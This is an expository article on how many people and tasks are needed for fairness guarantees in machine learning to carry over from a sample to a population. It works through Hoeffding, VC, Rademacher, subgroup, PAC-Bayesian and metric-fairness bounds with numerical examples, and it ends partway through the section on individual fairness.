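# Sample complexity of fair learning: how many people and how many tasks a fairness guarantee needs

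## What a sample can tell us about a population

Fair learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with classifiers whose mistakes fall evenly on the people they classify. A classifier here is a rule that sorts people into two classes, such as "will repay" and "will default". Fairness is a condition on a whole population, for instance that the classifier errs equally often on men and on women, but a researcher can only measure it on a sample. The sample complexity of fair learning is the number of observations sufficient, or necessary, for fairness and accuracy on the sample to carry over to the population. In the simplest setting, the observations are n people. In other settings, each person faces many prediction problems, called tasks, and the tasks are also a sample, of size m, so researchers need to find both how many people and how many tasks are required.

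A lender might train a classifier on the records of 2,000 past borrowers and find that it errs for 10% of the men and 10% of the women in those records. These equal rates may be a poor guide to its errors on next year's applicants. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, tested for this problem on COMPAS, a widely used set of records on criminal defendants in Florida. They trained neural networks with four methods. One minimised error alone, and the other three also penalised unfairness, measured as the gap between the average prediction for men and for women. With all four methods, the gap in the training data differed noticeably from the gap on fresh data, especially when there were few training records. Some of the fairness penalties narrowed this difference slightly, while others widened it, in some cases doubling it.

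A lender's figures can fail to hold for future applicants because the population has changed, or because the sample was unrepresentative by chance. The theory of sample complexity deals with the second problem. It assumes that each person, represented by a vector of features x, is drawn independently from one unknown distribution P, and that future applicants come from the same P. This assumption can fail in lending, because applicants who know what goes into a credit score open accounts and take out loans to raise it. Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024), in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, point out that the standard results do not directly apply once people adjust their features to the classifier.

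A finite sample cannot determine a population rate exactly, and any sample might be very unrepresentative by chance. A guarantee therefore allows for both. The tolerance ε is how far the sample rate may lie from the population rate, and the failure probability δ is the chance, over the draw of the sample, that the distance exceeds ε. Sample complexity depends on both ε and δ. Leslie Valiant introduced this framework, called "probably approximately correct" learning, in 1984. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) explains that "probably" refers to the confidence 1 − δ and "approximately" to the tolerance ε.

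### A classifier fixed in advance

Suppose first that the lender bought its classifier from another firm, so that its own records played no part in making it. Write 1 for each borrower whom the classifier gets wrong and 0 for each one it gets right. These are n independent draws whose expected value is the true error rate. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far the average of such draws can stray. For independent values between 0 and 1 with expected value μ,

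P( |sample average − μ| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 738 people. So if the bought classifier errs on 10% of 738 sampled borrowers, the lender can state with 95% confidence that its true error rate lies between 5% and 15%. Tightening the tolerance ε to 0.01 raises the sample to 18,445 people, because n grows with the square of 1/ε. Cutting the failure probability δ from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 raises it only from 738 to 1,521, because n depends on δ through a logarithm. The formula does not include the size of the population or the complexity of the classifier.

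### A classifier chosen from the data

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a classifier that the lender trained on the sample, because the lender chose the classifier for doing well on those people, so the draws are no longer independent of it. An extreme case is a lookup table that stores the outcome of every past borrower and predicts repayment for anyone new. Its training error is zero for men, women and any other group, even though it has learned nothing about which new borrowers will repay.

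Picking the classifier that does best on a small sample can mislead a lender even when no classifier has memorised the sample. Suppose a lender tests 1,000 classifiers on ten borrowers, and each classifier decides by tossing its own fair coin for every borrower. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right all ten times, but the chance that at least one of them will be is about 62%. A lender who keeps the best performer will therefore probably end up with a classifier that has a perfect record on the sample and a true error rate of one half.

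The remedy is uniform convergence. Let H, the hypothesis class, be the set of classifiers the learner may choose from. Uniform convergence holds when the sample error is within ε of the true error for every classifier in H simultaneously. The bound then applies to whichever classifier the learner chooses, however it searched. It also implies that the classifier with the lowest sample error has a true error at most 2ε above that of the best classifier in H, the one with the lowest true error. This is because the chosen classifier's true error is at most its sample error plus ε, its sample error is no higher than the best classifier's, and the best classifier's sample error is at most its true error plus ε.

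For a finite class of N classifiers, we can easily compute the sample size needed for all the estimates to be accurate at once. The probability that at least one estimate is off by ε or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound), so it is at most δ if each of them is at most δ/N. The requirement becomes n ≥ ln(2N/δ)/(2ε²). With ε = δ = 0.05, a million classifiers require 3,501 people, less than five times as many as a single classifier.

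The same reasoning applies to fairness measurements. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) derives two conditions under which a gap between two groups' average scores, measured on training data, carries over to the population. The predictor must not depend too heavily on the particular people in the sample, and neither group can be a vanishingly small share of the population.

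### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Most classes in use are infinite. For example, "approve if income is at least a" is a different classifier for each real number a, and the union bound is useless when N is infinite. But most of these classifiers can't be told apart on any given sample. If n borrowers have n different incomes, their labels depend only on where the cutoff falls among those incomes, so the class produces only n + 1 different labellings of the sample.

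The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, generalizes this idea. A class H shatters a set of points if, for every way of labeling the points 0 or 1, some classifier in H produces that labeling. The VC dimension d of H is the size of the largest set that H shatters.

Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1. A cutoff can be placed on either side of a single income, so the class shatters one point. No cutoff approves the lower of two incomes and refuses the higher, so the class shatters no pair.

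Half-spaces are the classifiers that compare a weighted sum of the features with a cutoff, as many credit scorecards do. In the plane, a straight line can separate three points in all eight possible ways, provided they do not lie on one line. No set of four points can be separated in every way. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. If the four form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. Gourdeau gives the general argument for k dimensions. Half-spaces shatter the k + 1 points consisting of the origin and the k unit vectors. They cannot shatter any k + 2 points, because Radon's theorem divides those points into two sets whose convex hulls overlap, and no half-space can separate two such sets. The VC dimension is therefore k + 1, so a linear scorecard with 20 features has d = 21.

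Sauer's lemma connects the dimension to the number of labellings. A class of VC dimension d produces at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ (en/d)^d

different labellings of n points (the inequality holds for n ≥ d), where C(n,i) is the number of ways of choosing i points out of n and e ≈ 2.718. For a fixed d this is of order n^d. For 1,000 people and d = 3 the sum is about 167 million. The number of conceivable labellings, 2^1000, has 302 digits.

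The union bound cannot use this count directly, because two classifiers that agree on the whole sample may still differ on other people and so have different true errors. The standard proof therefore adds a second, imaginary sample of n people. If some classifier's error on the real sample differs from its true error by more than ε, then with probability at least one half its errors on the two samples differ by more than ε/2. That event depends only on the 2n people in the samples, whom the class can label in at most about (2n)^d ways. Each person in the real sample is then paired with one in the imaginary sample, and a coin toss decides whether the two swap places. For any one labelling, a large difference between the samples is exponentially unlikely by Hoeffding's inequality. Applying the union bound over all the labellings gives a bound of roughly (2n)^d·exp(−cnε²) for some constant c.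 The first factor grows like a power of n and the second shrinks exponentially, so the product soon drops below δ. If the class shattered sets of every size, the first factor would be 2^(2n), and for small ε the argument would give no guarantee.

Solving for n gives the theorem that Diana and colleagues list among their preliminaries: uniform convergence holds with probability at least 1 − δ once n is of order (d·log n + log(1/δ))/ε². Bun, Nissim and Stemmer (2018), in *Simultaneous Private Learning of Multiple Concepts*, quote a version with explicit constants,

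n ≥ (64/ε²)·( d·ln(6/ε) + ln(8/δ) ).

At ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 252,000 people for a single income threshold and 2.7 million for the 20-feature scorecard, whereas a classifier fixed in advance needs 738. In practice, far fewer people usually suffice, because the constant 64 is chosen so that the proof holds for every distribution and every class of dimension d. The formula does establish how the requirement scales with d and ε. Even this is of limited help for very large neural networks, since their VC dimension often exceeds the size of any available sample, and Gourdeau notes that the standard theory has not explained why such networks work well.

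### Agnostic and realizable learning

The 1/ε² in these bounds applies to agnostic learning, which does not assume that any classifier in H is right about everyone. The learner aims to come within ε of the lowest error of any classifier in H. Learning is realizable if some classifier in H makes no mistakes on the population. The learner can then discard every classifier that errs even once on the sample, and the required sample size falls to order d/ε.

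The saving arises because an error rate of zero is much easier to tell from 5% than 30% is from 35%. When the true rate is in the middle of the range, the observed rate varies from sample to sample by roughly 1/√n. But if a classifier's true error rate is above ε, the probability that it makes no mistakes on n people is at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than exp(−εn). For ε = δ = 0.05, 60 people are enough for such a classifier to make at least one mistake with probability at least 95%, whereas estimating its error rate to within 0.05 takes the 738 people computed earlier.

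These rates are settled for classification into two classes. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026) restates them. In the realizable case, (d + log(1/δ))/ε people are necessary and sufficient, up to a constant factor. In the agnostic case, 1/ε becomes 1/ε². In 2016, Steve Hanneke found the first algorithm to attain the realizable rate without an extra factor of log(1/ε). The lower bounds matter as much as the upper bounds here, because they show that any algorithm that must work for every distribution needs a number of people that grows at least linearly with d.

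Fair learning is mostly agnostic because two applicants with identical files may behave differently, so a perfect classifier rarely exists. When one does exist, much of the fairness problem disappears, since its error rate is zero for everybody. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, therefore allow H to be unrelated to the true labellings.

### Rademacher complexity

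VC dimension applies to functions with two values. Fairness often calls for statements about functions with a whole range of values, such as the rate at which a person suffers errors, and for these a different measure of richness is convenient. Give each of the n people in a sample a random sign, +1 or −1, by tossing a fair coin. Then look for the function in the class F whose values best match the signs. The Rademacher complexity of F is the quality of the best match, averaged over coin tosses and samples:

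R(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where σᵢ is the sign of person i (for an infinite class, read "supremum" for "max"). The signs are pure noise, so a good match reveals a capacity to fit noise. A class with one function scores 0, and a class of ±1-valued functions that shatters every sample of n people scores 1. A class of VC dimension d has complexity of order √(d/n).

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, turned this quantity into error bounds. With the outputs of the classifiers written as ±1, the basic one has the form

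true error ≤ sample error + R(H) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all classifiers in H simultaneously. The last term is what Hoeffding's inequality gives for one classifier and one direction of error, so R(H) is the surcharge for having chosen. Setting √(d/n) equal to ε gives back the agnostic rate, n of order d/ε².

The measure is useful because it follows simple rules when someone builds complicated functions out of simple ones. Later arguments need two of them.

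The complexity of a sum of two classes is at most the sum of their complexities: R(F + G) ≤ R(F) + R(G), where F + G contains every function f + g with f from F and g from G. This holds because choosing the best f and the best g separately gives a match at least as good as choosing them as a pair. Bartlett and Mendelson show that this bound cannot be improved in general, because if F and G are the same class, F + G includes 2f for every f in F and therefore has at least twice the complexity of F.

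The other rule is that applying a function φ to the output of every member of F multiplies the complexity by at most L if φ is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. (Bartlett and Mendelson state the factor as 2L, for functions with φ(0) = 0, because their definition takes the absolute value of the match; without the absolute value, the factor is L.) The distance |r − γ| between an error rate r and a target γ is 1-Lipschitz in r, so passing from rates to distances does not increase the complexity bound. A yes-or-no test such as "is the distance greater than α?" jumps from 0 to 1, so it is not Lipschitz for any finite L. The usual solution is to replace the jump with a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a width w, which is Lipschitz with L = 1/w. A narrower ramp gives a larger complexity bound, so the guarantee needs more people.

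### Randomised classifiers and two kinds of promise

Suppose one classifier errs on 10% of men and 20% of women, and another errs on 20% of men and 10% of women. A lender that tosses a fair coin for each applicant to choose between them errs on 15% of both groups. This mixture is a randomised classifier, which is a probability distribution over H from which the lender draws a classifier for each prediction. Its error on a person is the probability that the classifier drawn gets that person wrong. Fair-learning algorithms rely on randomisation because each error rate of a mixture is a weighted average of the error rates of the classifiers in it, which makes the fairness constraints linear and much easier to optimise. Randomisation also makes equality alone easy to reach. Approving each person with probability one half gives everyone an error rate of exactly 50%. This mixture is useless for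 prediction, but Kearns and colleagues use it to show that their fairness constraints always have at least one solution.

For ordinary error, randomising does not raise the sample complexity. If every classifier in H has a sample error within ε of its true error, the same holds for any weighted average, or mixture, of them. Bartlett and Mendelson prove that adding all mixtures to a class leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged. Kearns and colleagues warn that this argument fails for their notion of fairness, which depends on the fraction of people whose error rate is too far from a common value. For a mixture, this fraction is not the average of the fractions for its classifiers, so they have to prove uniform convergence for randomised classifiers directly.

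These tools have to support two kinds of fairness guarantee. A group guarantee divides the population by an attribute such as race or sex and requires some statistic, often the error rate, to be about the same in each part. It is easy to check on any data, but it covers only averages, so a person in a well-treated group may still fare badly. An individual guarantee applies to particular people, for example by requiring that similar applicants receive similar treatment. It means more to the person concerned, but Kearns and colleagues argue that earlier versions were hard to put into practice because they needed either strong assumptions about how the data arise or an agreed measure of similarity between people. Their own proposal, average individual fairness, requires nearly everyone to have about the same error rate over many tasks, so tasks have to be sampled as well as people.

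## Group fairness on one task: how many people are needed

A group's false positive rate is harder to estimate than a classifier's overall error rate because most of the sample isn't used to calculate it. For a tool that predicts which defendants will reoffend, the error rate is an average over all defendants. A group's false positive rate is the share of people wrongly predicted to reoffend among only those members of the group who do not.

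Suppose a group makes up 2% of defendants, and half of its members do not reoffend. Then only one defendant in 100 is relevant to the group's false positive rate. For a tool fixed in advance, by Hoeffding's inequality, 738 relevant people are enough to estimate the rate to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. A researcher who samples defendants at random needs about 74,000 of them to get 738 relevant people on average, and about 78,400 to have a 95% chance of getting at least that many. Estimating the tool's overall error rate with the same precision and confidence takes only 738 defendants. In general, if a fraction P of the population is relevant to a rate, the required sample grows by a factor of about 1/P.

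### Detecting a gap between two groups

Equalized odds, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016, requires two groups to have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate (the share of people with a positive label whom the classifier labels positive). In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues worked out how many people's data it takes to check this condition, and how many to learn a classifier that meets it.

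Exact equality is too much to ask of a sample. If one group has two relevant members and the other has three, the first rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 and the second 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so they can match only at 0 or 1. Woodworth and colleagues therefore let the rates differ by up to α. Their test measures both gaps on the sample and declares discrimination if the larger one exceeds α/2. With probability at least 1 − δ it clears a perfectly fair classifier and catches one whose true gap is α or more, provided that

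n > 16·ln(32/δ) / (α²·P_min),

where P_min is the population share of the rarest combination of group and label. In the example P_min is 0.01, and with α = δ = 0.05 the formula gives 4.1 million people.

Most of the increase from 74,000 to 4.1 million comes from the harder problem of telling a gap of 0 from a gap of 0.05. The proof allows an error of at most α/4 in each of the two rates, and a tolerance four times as tight requires sixteen times as many people. The remaining factor of about 3.5 comes from covering four rates simultaneously and from round constants in the proof.

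Woodworth and colleagues measure fairness with conditional rates, and they call the resulting dependence on 1/P_min unavoidable under their definition. Measuring joint frequencies, such as the share of all defendants who belong to the group, do not reoffend and get flagged, would avoid it. They reject this because if the group's non-reoffenders make up only α/10 of the population, the tool can flag every one of them and still pass the test, since the joint frequency changes by at most α/10.

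### The price of choosing the classifier

If the learner picks its classifier from a class H of VC dimension d, the sample must include enough relevant people for uniform convergence over H. The sampled group members who do not reoffend are an independent sample from their own part of the population, and the VC dimension of H is no larger there. By the standard theorem, of order d/ε² of them suffice, up to a logarithmic factor, so the total sample needed is of order d/(ε²P). The explicit formula that Bun and colleagues quote gave 2.7 million people for a scorecard with 20 features. If all of these have to be relevant people, the total is 270 million. The formula's constants are very loose, but the factor of 100 comes from the rarity of the group and would remain with better constants.

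*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gives this kind of guarantee for a practical learning method. The algorithm looks for the randomised classifier with the lowest sample error among those that nearly satisfy the fairness constraints on the sample. The constraints need some slack because the best fair classifier for the population will usually have some fairness gap on the sample by chance, and strict constraints would rule it out. For a class of finite VC dimension, the slack for group a and label y is proportional to 1/√n_ay + 1/√n_y, where n_ay is the number of sampled people in group a with label y, and n_y is the number with label y across all groups.

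The learned classifier's true error then exceeds that of the best fair randomised classifier by an amount of order 1/√n, while its unfairness towards group a on label y exceeds the permitted level by an amount of order 1/√n_ay. The whole sample contributes to accuracy, but only the few people in group a with label y contribute to fairness for that group and label. As with ordinary error, randomisation does not increase the number of people needed.

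These bounds are conservative. At δ = 0.05 the theory requires the constant in front of the slack to be at least 3.48, even for a class with zero complexity, so 738 relevant people would justify a slack no smaller than 0.13. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues ignored this and tried slacks from 0.001 to 0.1 on four data sets of between 7,918 and 60,420 records, holding out a quarter of each for testing. Nearly every method they compared removed much of the disparity on the held-out records with little loss of accuracy.

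### Keeping the VC dimension out of the fairness bound

In this analysis the complexity of H makes both accuracy and fairness more expensive. Woodworth and colleagues found a way to keep it out of the fairness guarantee, by splitting the sample in two. On one half, the learner picks the classifier in H with the lowest error among those with a small gap. On the other half, it corrects that classifier by choosing four probabilities: the chance of a positive final prediction for each combination of the classifier's output and the person's group. These four numbers are all that the correction has to learn, however rich H was. The two halves together need a sample of order

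n ≈ (d/ε² + 1/α²) / P_min

to come within ε of the accuracy of the best non-discriminatory classifier in H, with a gap of at most α. The fairness term 1/(α²·P_min) matches the cost of merely detecting discrimination in a single classifier.

If d = 21, ε = 0.05, P_min = 0.01 and constants are ignored, tightening α from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the number of people needed from 880,000 to 1.84 million. If d multiplied the fairness term as well, the second figure would be at least 21 million. This saving requires the correction step. Woodworth and colleagues construct a case in which the constrained training step alone has a probability of at least one half of leaving a gap that grows with the number of classifiers in H.

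Relying on the correction alone, without the training constraint, is simpler but can greatly reduce accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, a person's group matches the label with probability 1 − ε and one other feature matches it with probability 1 − 2ε, which are 95% and 90% for ε = 0.05. The most accurate classifier uses only the group. Its output carries no information beyond group membership, so the correction can make it fair only by making its predictions constant, and constant predictions are wrong half the time. A classifier that used only the feature would have been fair with 10% error. If training has already reduced the gap to g, removing the rest lowers accuracy by at most g. The formula therefore includes d/P_min, because the training step has to control the gap in the rarest combination of group and label for every classifier in H.

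This saving requires the final classifier to use each person's group when it makes a prediction, which the law or the available data may not allow. The method of Agarwal and colleagues needs group membership only during training. The training step of Woodworth and colleagues is also computationally intractable for almost any interesting hypothesis class, so their result shows what a sample permits more than it provides a practical method.

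### More than two classes

The dependence on each group's own sample size persists when a classifier has more than two outcomes, such as approve, refuse and refer to a loan officer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, bound the excess violation of each fairness constraint by optimisation error, the error in estimating how common the groups and labels are, and a multiple of

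Σ √( (d·ln(e·n_a/d) + ln(k²/δ)) / n_a ),

where the sum runs over the groups, n_a is the number of people sampled from group a and k is the number of classes. Here d is the pseudo-dimension, the counterpart of the VC dimension for functions with numerical values. Take d = 21, four classes, δ = 0.05, and a sample with 98,000 people from the majority and 2,000 from a minority. The majority's term is then 0.05 and the minority's is 0.25, before constant factors. When a label is rare within a group, the multiplier in front of the sum is larger as well.

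Under this formula, each additional group makes every constraint harder to guarantee. This is probably an artefact of the proof, because in the two-class bound of Agarwal and colleagues, the guarantee for one group depends only on that group's count and the counts for the whole sample.

### PAC-Bayesian bounds

All the bounds so far depend on the whole of H, including classifiers that the learner would never have picked. In a PAC-Bayesian bound, the price depends on how far the data moved the learner. Before seeing any data, the learner fixes a prior π, a probability distribution over H. After training it holds another distribution, the posterior ρ, which serves as a randomised classifier. The VC dimension gives way to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them,

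KL(ρ‖π) = Σ ρ(h)·ln( ρ(h)/π(h) ).

This is zero if the data leave the prior unchanged. If the learner starts with equal weights on N classifiers and ends with all its weight on one, it equals ln N, the same term that appears in the union bound for a class of N classifiers.

Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, start from a bound by Luca Oneto and colleagues, which they extend to several measures of fairness. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true gap between groups a and b is at most the sample gap plus

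√( (KL + ln(4√n_a/δ)) / (2n_a) ) + √( (KL + ln(4√n_b/δ)) / (2n_b) ).

With a divergence of 5, δ = 0.05 and the same 2,000 and 98,000 people, the minority adds 0.057 to the bound and the majority adds 0.009. A group's rarity loosens the bound as much as before, but the complexity term can be far smaller. Bastian and colleagues then tighten the bound with a sharper inequality, and train the classifier by minimising a weighted sum of its guaranteed error and its guaranteed gap.

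They also extend the guarantee to deterministic classifiers, because a mixture can be fair even when none of its classifiers is. An example is the lender who tossed a coin between two classifiers with opposite biases.

The table gives their results for deterministic classifiers, averaged over five runs. The gap is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions, in percentage points. Adult is a census data set for predicting income, German is a data set on credit risk, and MEPS is a survey of medical expenditure. The group sizes are calculated from the published shares and an 80% training split.

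| Data set and attribute | Smaller group in training data | Gap on test data | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | about 12,900 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Adult, race | about 5,500 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| COMPAS, race | about 1,700 | 17.0 | 27.1 |
| COMPAS, gender | about 840 | 14.9 | 24.2 |
| German, gender | about 250 | 2.9 | 9.9 |
| German, age | about 120 | 3.9 | 19.2 |
| MEPS, gender | about 6,100 | 4.5 | 39.8 |
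| MEPS, race | about 4,600 | 6.3 | 38.9 |

On the Adult data, the guarantee is within three points of the measured gap, with far fewer people than a VC bound would require. On the German data, the margin more than doubles when the smaller group shrinks from 250 people to 120. MEPS doesn't fit the pattern, and Bastian and colleagues suggest that their search heuristics work badly on it because it has the most features.

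A classifier with a good fairness guarantee can also be inaccurate. The German classifier errs on 29.4% of test cases, while predicting good credit for everyone errs on 30% and has no gap. On Adult, the randomised classifier selected for its fairness guarantee on gender has a measured gap of only 0.9 points, but it errs on 42.6% of people, compared with 24% when predicting a low income for everyone.

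### Protecting every group in a large collection

So far the groups have been few and fixed in advance. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), Kearns and Roth, with Seth Neel and Steven Wu, showed that a classifier can treat such groups equally and still treat their intersections unequally. Suppose a population is half black and half white, and half men and half women, with race and gender independent. A classifier that approves all black men and all white women and refuses everyone else approves half of each race and half of each gender. It therefore passes any check that compares approval rates by race or gender alone, even though it refuses every black woman and every white man.

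This is an extreme case, but milder versions seem to be common. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up study by Kearns and colleagues found that standard fairness algorithms often met their constraints for single attributes but left substantial violations for groups defined by combinations of attributes.

The proposed remedy is to protect every group in a large class G at once. G might contain every group that one can define by combining race, gender, age band and so on. It can't contain every possible set of people. The set of all refused applicants has an approval rate of zero under any classifier, so only a classifier that treats everyone alike could be fair to every set. The requirement, called subgroup fairness, is that for every group g in G,

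| P(approve) − P(approve | g) | · P(g) ≤ t,

where P(g) is the group's share of the population and t is the tolerance. For the black women in the example, the gap is 1/2 and the share is 1/4, which makes a weighted violation of 1/8. For false positive rates, the weight is the share of people who belong to the group and have a negative label.

The weight P(g) makes uniform convergence possible. Multiplying out the left-hand side gives | P(approve)·P(g) − P(approve and g) |, which contains no conditional rates, only frequencies in the whole population, so every sampled person helps estimate all three. If each sample frequency is within ε of the truth, the weighted violation is off by at most about 3ε, however small the group. Without the weight, the error could be as large as 3ε/P(g), which has no limit if G contains ever smaller groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence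 (AI)* states the requirement without the weight, so no finite sample would suffice for a rich class G.

The VC dimensions of H and G enter as a sum. For a classifier h and a group g, the event "approved and in g" picks out some subset of the n sampled people. The number of subsets that can arise this way is at most the number of labellings that H produces multiplied by the number that G produces, and by Sauer's lemma these are at most (en/d_H)^d_H and (en/d_G)^d_G. The union bound takes the logarithm of the count, so the product turns into a sum, and the sample has to be of order

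n ≈ ( (d_H + d_G)·log n + log(1/δ) ) / t².

The number of people needed therefore grows slowly with the number of groups. If a group definition can require, exclude or ignore each of ten yes-or-no attributes, there are 3^10 = 59,049 groups. A class needs at least 2^d members to shatter d points, so d_G is at most 15. For one fixed classifier, it takes 2,935 people to estimate, to within 0.05 for all 59,049 groups, the share of the population that is both in the group and approved. This is about four times as many people as for one group.

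Computation is the harder problem, because finding the group with the worst violation is as hard as a form of agnostic learning that is intractable in the worst case. Ordinary learning heuristics often work anyway. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* sets up a game in which an auditor looks for the group with the worst violation and a learner responds.

### Do weights leave small groups unprotected?

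The required sample is small partly because of the weights. A group that makes up 2% of the population can never have a weighted violation above 0.02, so a tolerance of t = 0.05 does not restrict its treatment at all. Woodworth and colleagues rejected joint frequencies for this reason. Holding the group's gap to 0.05 requires t = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. Leaving out the complexity terms, the sample size in the general bound then scales with 1/t² = 1,000,000, while the sample needed to estimate the conditional rate directly scales with 1/(0.05²·0.02) = 20,000. Much of this fiftyfold difference arises because the general bound is loose, since it ignores how little the sample frequency of a rare event varies. An inequality that uses the variance would remove most of the difference.

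In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) object to the weights on principle. They argue that the weights make small groups count for less, even though minorities often suffer the most from discrimination. They imagine a classifier that gives the favourable outcome to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority makes up a fraction p of the population, the weighted violation is 0.7·p·(1 − p). This is 0.175 when the groups are of equal size and 0.014 when the minority is 2%, although the classifier treats the minority no better. In census data, they found that each group's violation tended to rise with its size, so a small group will rarely determine the overall score.

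Their alternative, differential fairness, compares every pair of groups defined by an intersection of the protected attributes. For each outcome, it takes the ratio of the two groups' probabilities of receiving that outcome, and it measures unfairness as the logarithm of the largest ratio. This extends the "80% rule" in US employment guidelines, which treats a ratio below 0.8 for a favourable outcome as evidence of adverse impact. In the example, the measure is ln 8 ≈ 2.08 whatever the size of the minority.

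Such a measure needs enough data in every intersection, and ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 of them. For one fixed classifier, estimating all 1,024 approval rates to within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes about 2,100 people in each intersection, or 2.2 million in total if the intersections are equally common. In practice they are not, so the total is larger and depends on how rare the rarest one is. Even this precision may be too low for a ratio, since a rate estimated as 0.10 could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15. If no sampled member of some intersection received a favourable outcome, the estimated ratio is zero or infinite. Foulds and colleagues allow a statistical model to estimate the rates for sparse intersections, but the estimate for a rare group then depends more on the model's assumptions than on observations of its members.

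A defender of weighting can reply that no method can certify what it has not observed, and as a claim about certification this is correct. If a group makes up one person in 100,000, a sample of 50,000 people has a 61% chance of containing none of its members. In that case, no procedure could distinguish two populations that differ only in how the classifier treats this group, because both would produce the same data. Foulds and colleagues accept part of the point, noting that simply deleting the weight from subgroup fairness would lose its generalisation guarantee.

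But the reply does not justify weighting by P(g) specifically, because that weight also discounts groups that are well sampled. In a sample of 100,000, a 2% group has about 2,000 members, enough to estimate its approval rate to within about 0.03. If that rate is 25 points below the average, sampling error cannot plausibly explain the gap, yet the weighted violation is only 0.005. The sampling error of a group's rate is proportional to 1/√(n·P(g)), so noise alone would justify a weight of about √P(g), which discounts small groups much less, and the rest of the discount is a choice about whom to protect. A weighted score also reports both small violations and unknown ones as small numbers. Reporting each group's gap with its own margin of error would distinguish the two.

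The factor 1/P comes from sampling at random from the whole population, so a researcher who can identify members of a group beforehand can avoid much of it. In the opening example, finding 738 relevant people takes 74,000 defendants when sampling at random, but only about 1,480 when sampling directly from the 2% group. Woodworth and colleagues say an advantage of their definition is that it gives institutions a reason to collect such data. Oversampling stops helping when the group is a single person, who has only one outcome on any one task.

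## Fairness promised to each person

A lender's classifier approves or refuses an applicant, and the decision is either right or wrong, so its error rate for her on this one task is 0% or 100%. The classifier can equalise these rates across applicants only by being right about all of them or wrong about all of them.

Randomising the classifier allows error rates between these extremes, but equalising them is still very demanding. Suppose a mixture of classifiers errs on every applicant with the same probability, below one half. For each applicant, classifiers that judge her correctly then hold more than half of the mixture's weight, so a weighted majority vote makes no mistakes. The lender can therefore equalise error rates below one half only if some weighted majority vote of its classifiers is perfect. Assuming that one exists is the kind of strong assumption for which Kearns and colleagues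 criticise earlier individual guarantees.

Two definitions avoid the problem. Metric fairness compares the predictions made about people instead of the errors, and requires similar people to receive similar predictions. Average individual fairness still compares error rates, but averages each person's rate over many tasks.

### Similar people, similar predictions

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed metric fairness in 2012. It needs a metric D, which gives every pair of people a distance between 0 and 1. *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) defines the metric separately for each task, since two people may be alike as borrowers and very different as applicants for a nursing job. If h(x) is the probability that a randomised classifier approves person x, metric fairness requires, for every pair of people,

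|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ D(x, x′).

Suppose a lender defines D as the difference in credit score divided by 500. Applicants with scores of 640 and 650 are 0.02 apart, so their chances of approval may differ by at most two percentage points. A fixed cutoff at 645 breaks the rule because it always approves the applicant with 650 and always refuses the one with 640.

No sample can establish that a classifier treats every pair of similar people in a population similarly, because the sample may miss a small set of people whom the classifier treats badly. *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (Rothblum and Yona, 2018) shows that requiring fairness for every pair can also make an easy learning problem computationally infeasible. In its construction, each person's correct label is one of the features. One possible metric puts everyone at distance 1 from everyone else, so every classifier is fair.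 Another pairs each person with someone at distance 0 who has the opposite label, so a fair classifier must treat both alike and err half the time. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the pairing can be hidden so well that no efficient algorithm can tell the two metrics apart. An efficient algorithm that must never be unfair therefore has to produce a useless classifier under both metrics.

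Their solution is to tolerate a small share of unfair pairs. Approximate metric fairness holds if, for two people drawn at random from P,

P( |h(x) − h(x′)| > D(x, x′) + s ) ≤ q,

where s is a small slack and q is the permitted share of unfair pairs. The accurate classifier in their construction passes this test under either metric, because two random people are almost never twins. It passes even when everyone has an identical twin who gets the opposite decision, so the relaxed promise is weak when each person closely resembles only a few others.

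The promise is stronger for large groups. If at most 1% of pairs are unfair, at most 10% of people can be in unfair pairs with more than 10% of the population. This holds for every group, whereas subgroup fairness covers only a collection G chosen beforehand. But every member of a group that makes up 0.5% of the population could be treated unfairly relative to everyone outside it, since those pairs make up just under 1% of all pairs.

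### From sampled pairs to the whole population

A sample of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each person belongs to n − 1 of them. Rothblum and Yona therefore put each person in only one pair, which leaves about n/2 independent pairs. Hoeffding's inequality then applies as before, provided the predictor is fixed in advance. Estimating the share of unfair pairs to within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 pairs, or 1,476 people.

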